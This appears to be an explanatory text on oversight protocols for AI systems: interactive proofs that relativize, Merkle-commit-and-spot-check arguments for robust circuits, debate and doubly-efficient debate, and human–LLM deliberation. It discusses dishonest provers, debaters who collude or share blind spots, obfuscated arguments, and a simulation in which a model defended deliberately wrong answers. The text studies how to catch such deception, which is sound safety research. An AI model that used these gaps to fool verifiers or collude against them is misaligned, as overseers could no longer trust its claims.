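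## Protocols for models that can only be queried

Many real checks mix calculation with queries. To check a delivery schedule, a program might run a simulator on thousands of traffic patterns, look up addresses in a database, ask a person whether each route looks safe, and combine the answers by fixed rules. The verifier can read the rules, but it can only query the simulator, the database and the person, so it treats all three as oracles. A single prover can't establish universal success here. It can still help with claims whose truth doesn't depend on just a few oracle answers, and a second prover who argues against the first can help with the rest.

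### Why AI safety researchers care about oracles

In AI safety, human judgement often decides whether a system has done what people wanted. According to Chen and colleagues, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, therefore treats people as oracles. The team holds that an interactive proof is relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes, meaning that it still works with an oracle.

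The team calls this rule a heuristic. They have not defined exactly which results fail to relativize, and they would welcome an application that broke the rule, because methods that don't relativize are often more powerful. The rule applies only when the verifier is something like a person, so a program that checks mathematical answers can use other methods. Relativizing is also not sufficient, because one shared oracle represents the limits of human intuition but not those of the AI system.

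### A limit on every protocol with one prover

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that a single prover can't always save the verifier much work. For any t, some t-step computations that query a random oracle can't be checked with far fewer than t queries.

Suppose a computation asks a million yes/no questions and outputs whether the number of yes answers is even. A dishonest prover picks one question at random, reports the opposite answer, and otherwise behaves honestly. As with the hidden failure in the previous section, the verifier can detect the lie only by asking the same question. With 10,000 queries, it has a 1% chance of detecting it.

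The earlier failure was hidden among exponentially many strings, but here the computation is short enough that an honest prover can carry out all of it. The dishonest prover does no more work than the honest one, so the limit also applies when provers have limited computing power. Adding more rounds of questions doesn't help either.

The proof relies on computations whose result changes when one answer changes, which suggests looking at computations without this property.

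### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues describe the task as an oracle-aided circuit, which has ordinary gates as well as gates that send a query to the oracle and output the answer. The verifier has a short description of the circuit but can't make all of the circuit's queries.

A circuit is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the circuit's output. When later questions depend on earlier answers, changing one answer can change the questions that follow. The definition uses the oracle's true answers to these new questions, except where those answers are also among the permitted changes. A circuit whose first question decides which of two unrelated investigations to carry out may therefore not be robust, even if each investigation is.

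The definition covers every input, but the soundness proof uses it only when the prover's claim is false. For soundness, it is enough that changing a few answers cannot make a false claim look true.

### Committing to every answer and checking a sample

For robust circuits, Chen and colleagues combine a Merkle-tree commitment with Kilian's argument, both described earlier:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation, lists every question with its answer, and sends the root of the list's Merkle tree.
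2. The prover shows that it knows a list that matches the root, contains the questions the circuit would ask given the listed answers, and makes the circuit accept.
3. The verifier picks random positions in the list, and the prover reveals the entries there.
4. The verifier puts the revealed questions to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs.

If the claim is false, step 2 forces the prover to commit to a list with some wrong answers. Because the circuit is robust, these must make up more than a fraction ε of the list. The probability that q random checks all miss them is at most (1 − ε)^q. The prover also has a tiny chance of succeeding by breaking the hash function or cheating in step 2.

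Suppose a check needs a million human judgements and can tolerate errors in 1% of them. If more than 1% are wrong, 460 random spot checks have less than a 1% chance of finding no errors, since 0.99⁴⁶⁰ is just under 0.01. At one minute per judgement, a person would need about eight years of full-time work to make all million judgements, but only a day to make 460. A billion judgements would need the same number of spot checks.

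The spot checks are unreliable for detecting lower error rates. If 0.1% of the answers are wrong, 460 checks miss all the errors about 63% of the time. An honest prover with the same error rate, such as an AI system that predicts human judgements with 99.9% accuracy, would fail at least one check about 37% of the time, even when its claim is true. The verifier could allow a few mismatches, but it would then need more checks.

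The protocol also assumes that the oracle is a fixed function. A simulator meets this assumption if the verifier can choose the simulator's random bits, but a person who answers the same query differently on different days does not.

### Which claims about plans are robust

A claim that a plan's success probability exceeds a threshold can be robust to sampling error if there is a margin between the claimed probability and the probabilities the verifier wants to reject. Suppose the prover claims a success probability of at least 90%, and the verifier wants to reject plans that succeed at most 88% of the time. The verifier sends a short random seed, which a fixed program expands into a million strings of random bits. The circuit runs the simulator on every string and accepts if at least 89.5% of the runs succeed.

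The fraction of successes varies randomly by only about 0.03 percentage points, so a plan that succeeds 90% of the time will pass. For a plan that succeeds 88% of the time to pass, the prover would have to falsify about 1.5% of the answers. With 460 spot checks, the verifier detects this at least 99% of the time. Without a prover, the verifier would need about 5,300 runs to tell the two plans apart with a 1% risk of error.

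A prover saves the verifier more work as the margin shrinks. With a margin of 0.2 percentage points instead of 2, the verifier needs about 4,600 spot checks with a prover and about 490,000 runs without one. The prover has to run the simulator on a hundred times as many strings as it would for the 2-point margin, to keep random variation small compared with the margin.

Universal success has no margin because, if a plan fails on only one of ℓ strings, changing that answer makes the claim look true. The circuit therefore tolerates no wrong answers, and the verifier needs roughly ℓ spot checks. Strong cyclic success has the same problem when a single overlooked outcome leads into a trap. A prover also saves the verifier little when the claim is that failures are very rare, as the previous section explained.

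### One query to a low-degree oracle

Chen and colleagues have another protocol for circuits that aren't robust. It requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial O that the verifier can query at any point of a finite field. The prover encodes its list of questions as a polynomial G and the answers as a polynomial F, so that G(i) is question number i and F(z) = O(G(z)) for every z. The prover commits to both polynomials and proves that the circuit accepts with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random point u, has the prover reveal G(u) and F(u), and queries O once to check that O(G(u)) = F(u).

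As a small example, let O(x) = x(2 − x), which gives 0, 1 and 0 at x = 0, 1 and 2. A computation asks about 2 and then about 0, and both answers are 0. The prover commits to

G(z) = 4 − 2z and F(z) = −4z² + 12z − 8.

Modulo 101, if the verifier draws u = 10, the prover reveals G(10) = 85 and F(10) = 15. The verifier queries the oracle at 85, gets 15, and accepts.

A prover that claims the answer to "0" is 1 must commit to a different F, such as z − 1. This polynomial gives the false answers 0 and 1 at z = 1 and z = 2, but it equals 9 at z = 10, so the verifier rejects. The false polynomial agrees with the true one at no more than two of the 101 points.

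The chance that a wrong F goes undetected is at most the number of questions times the degree of O, divided by the size of the field. For a million questions, degree 10 and a field of about 2¹²⁷ elements, this bound is below 10⁻³¹. Barbara and colleagues note that their impossibility argument doesn't apply to low-degree oracles, because two different low-degree polynomials are never close.

The protocol is most naturally used with a database, where the verifier trusts the owner to calculate the polynomial from the stored table. It doesn't suit human judges because they can't supply such a polynomial.

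### What the protocols cost

Chen and colleagues also give protocols for robust circuits that are sound against provers with unlimited computing power. These protocols use an interactive proof of proximity because they can't rely on a hash function. In such a proof, the verifier reads only a few entries of a long list and has to reject only if the list is far from every acceptable one. The prover supplies the entries, and the verifier sends the queries to the oracle and uses GKR to confirm that the circuit makes them. If later queries depend on earlier answers, the prover first sends checksums of the list, which prevent it from switching between similar lists.

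In the table, ℓ is the number of questions, D the depth of the circuit, n the length of the input, and d the number of levels of questions, where the questions at each level may depend on the answers to earlier ones. The entries omit constants, most logarithmic factors, and factors that depend on the desired soundness and the length of each question.

| Setting | Sound against | Oracle queries | Verifier's time | Rounds |
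|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, one level of questions | Every prover | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | D |
| Robust, d levels | Every prover | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| Robust, any number of levels | Limited provers | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Constant |
| Low-degree oracle | Limited provers | 1 | n | log n |

Soundness against every prover requires a lot of work from the verifier. With ℓ = 1,000,000 questions, depth D = 100 and ε = 1%, εℓD is a million, so the verifier makes few queries but does about as much work as it would by reading the whole list. A circuit that tolerates 1% wrong answers also tolerates 0.01%, so the verifier can choose the smaller ε, which makes both εℓD and 1/ε equal to 10,000.

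Chen and colleagues have not tested any of these protocols. They say the next step is to run experiments, including some to find out which realistic tasks are robust.

### Two provers who disagree

In a debate, one prover makes a claim and another disputes it in front of the verifier. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Chen and colleagues recount that the 2018 paper also showed that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, and that this result relativizes.

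As explained earlier, a verifier that plays the opponent's side at random in the game that a quantified formula describes almost never exposes a lie. In a debate, a second prover plays that side and tries to win. When the game ends, every variable is 0 or 1, so the verifier can evaluate the formula with ordinary oracle queries and needs no polynomials.

The same idea can check a success count. Suppose a prover claims that Three coins succeeds on seven of its eight strings, and the verifier has only a simulator. The prover splits its count by the value of the next coin, and the opponent chooses a half to dispute:

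| Claim | Prover's split | True counts | Opponent disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 successes in all | 3 with x₁ = 0, 4 with x₁ = 1 | 1 and 4 | x₁ = 0 |
| 3 with x₁ = 0 | 1 with x₂ = 0, 2 with x₂ = 1 | 0 and 1 | x₂ = 0 |
| 1 with x₁ = x₂ = 0 | 0 with x₃ = 0, 1 with x₃ = 1 | 0 and 0 | x₃ = 1 |

The verifier runs the simulator once, on (0, 0, 1), sees the plan fail, and rejects. If the original count had been correct, an honest prover could have split it correctly every time, and the opponent could not have exposed an error. For a plan with 40 random bits, a debate takes 40 rounds and one run of the simulator. Sum-check uses a random point on a polynomial to merge the two halves into one claim, while debate relies on the opponent to pick the false half.

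Universal success is even easier to check, because the opponent can refute a false claim by naming one failing string. An opponent can also expose a false path of 2³⁰⁰ steps in 300 rounds by choosing, in each round, the half that contains the impossible step. In all these cases, though, the honest party may need exponential time to work out what to say.

### Debate with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for exponential time when the task takes only polynomial time. In its protocols, the honest debater does little more work than solving the task would take, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

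In one protocol, the debaters repeatedly halve the computation, as with the false path above, until one step is left. The verifier makes a constant number of oracle queries. Its running time grows with the memory the task uses, because the verifier has to read the intermediate states.

Cross-examination doesn't require reading these states. The verifier and the debaters can question copies of each debater that can't communicate with one another, for example by running the same language model again without the earlier messages. The first debater writes out the entire computation, the second points to a mistaken step, and the verifier looks only at that step and the few earlier entries it depends on.

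The task can include judging a plan. One debater proposes the plan and argues step by step that it will work. If people could check the whole argument given enough time, the verifier needs to consult them about only a constant number of steps.

### Judges who give different answers

People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow an oracle that answers yes with some probability. In each round, the first debater states the probability that the next answer will be yes. Each debater then contributes a random number, and the sum determines the answer, so neither can control it alone. The second debater may stop the debate at any point and challenge the latest probability. The verifier then asks the oracle that question many times and compares the share of yes answers with the stated probability.

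In one of their examples, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes a study and predicts that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the other model objects, human raters judge the study, and the first model wins if about three-quarters of them find one.

Small errors in many probabilities could add up, so the protocol needs a limit on their combined effect. A task has Lipschitz constant K if changing every probability by at most d changes the chance of the final result by less than Kd. As with robustness, a margin helps, because it lowers K. For a majority vote over a million answers, K is about 2.5 if each answer is yes with probability 0.9, but about 800 if the probability is 0.5.

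The number of oracle queries grows as K² and doesn't depend on the length of the task, but the constants are large. Even with K = 1, the published protocol needs roughly 20 million samples when a debater challenges a step. For a task with a million judgements, collecting all of them would take fewer queries. A tighter analysis might reduce the 20 million, but for now the theorem shows how the number of queries grows without giving a practical protocol.

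### Objections to debate and the replies

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two models with the right incentives and equal abilities, at least one of which tells the truth. The honesty requirement depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Doubly-efficient debate partly answers this objection, because the honest debater can win against a much stronger opponent. But the theorem assumes that whichever debater ought to win is honest. If both debaters are trained from the same model and share a blind spot, or if they cooperate, neither points out the error.

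Debate is also difficult when the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but not where the error is. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*, and met it in debates about physics questions. A dishonest debater gives a long argument in which each step is probably right. The honest debater can say only that there is a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that is correct. A plan that fails on one string out of 2⁴⁰ poses the same problem, since an opponent who can't find that string has nothing to show the verifier.

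Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the whole argument can be written out and checked by people, but acknowledge that powerful AI systems may reason in ways that have no such transcript. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, a later paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, proposes replacing the opponent with an estimator that assigns probabilities to the prover's claims, so it doesn't have to find the flaw.

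According to UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, that protocol's estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm. The argument also has to be stable, which independent pieces of evidence can help ensure. UK AISI expects most real computations to have at least one unstable point, and it describes every current debate protocol as insufficient in some way.

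### Objections to a single prover and the replies

Supporters of debate argue that proofs with one prover fail when they involve human judgement. Chen and colleagues reply that this is true only of some computations. They argue that human judgement is unreliable anyway, so a result that depends on a single answer isn't very meaningful, and a well-designed task should be robust.

This reply is weaker for tasks in which every part has to be right. Both groups use the example of a long legal contract, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. The claim that every passage of a contract is correct has the same form as a claim of universal success. If one passage out of 10,000 is wrong, 460 spot checks find it less than 5% of the time, whereas an honest opponent that had noticed the error could point to it.

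Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, such as asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human mistakes but doesn't make such a task robust against a dishonest prover. If ℓ questions all matter and r people answer each one, the prover only has to falsify about r/2 of the rℓ answers, which is a fraction 1/(2ℓ).

Asking more people also doesn't correct errors they share, and debate has the same problem. UK AISI notes that human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time. In both approaches, the oracle's answers define what counts as correct, so a protocol can work perfectly and still confirm a mistake that most people would make.

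### When a person carries out the checks

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead models a person with limited time and attention who questions a language model about its claim. The claim is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. The person may carry out a check incorrectly, and the language model may fail to answer adequately even when its claim is true.

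The analysis needs three numbers for each check:

- q is the largest probability that a correctly performed check passes a false claim.
- c is the smallest probability that the person performs the check correctly.
- a is the smallest probability that an honest model gives an adequate answer.

A false claim passes a check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). The person keeps a running score that starts at 1 and divides it by this bound after every pass. They accept the claim once the score reaches 1/δ and reject it after any failed check. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of accepting a false claim is at most δ, however the model adapts its answers. As with the betting monitor described earlier, this holds because the score can't grow on average when the claim is false. If K passed checks are enough to reach 1/δ, and a and c are the same for each check, the person accepts a true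 claim with probability at least (ac)ᴷ.

More checks reduce the risk of accepting a false claim but increase the risk of rejecting a true one. In one of their examples, a review must use between 2 and 11 checks to keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 10% and the chance of rejecting a true one below 20%.

Smaller checks can help if they are much easier to perform. Suppose someone has to check a claimed product of two matrices. Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions about human effort, a person who multiplies the matrices directly gets the right answer about 93.8% of the time, so a false claim could pass up to 6.2% of the time. The person can instead multiply both sides by a random vector and compare the results, which catches a wrong product at least half the time. Five such checks reduce that limit to 3.3%, and a true claim still passes at least 91% of the time.

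Plans with many requirements are much harder to check. Consider a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as "these two sessions don't share a speaker". A wrong schedule fails at least one of them. The person checks randomly chosen requirements and performs each check correctly with probability 0.9. Reaching δ = 5% takes 332 passed checks, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule is then below 10⁻¹⁵. To raise that guarantee to 90%, the person would have to perform about 99.97% of checks correctly, so it would be easier to go through all 100 requirements once.

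These guarantees also require c to hold after every possible conversation, including one in which the model words true answers so that they are hard to check. Nobody has measured whether people can meet this condition. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, but the questioner didn't follow their acceptance rule. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of them, or 9% when Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model. On a harder set of questions, with Sonnet answering normally, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged, but only 25% of its correct ones.
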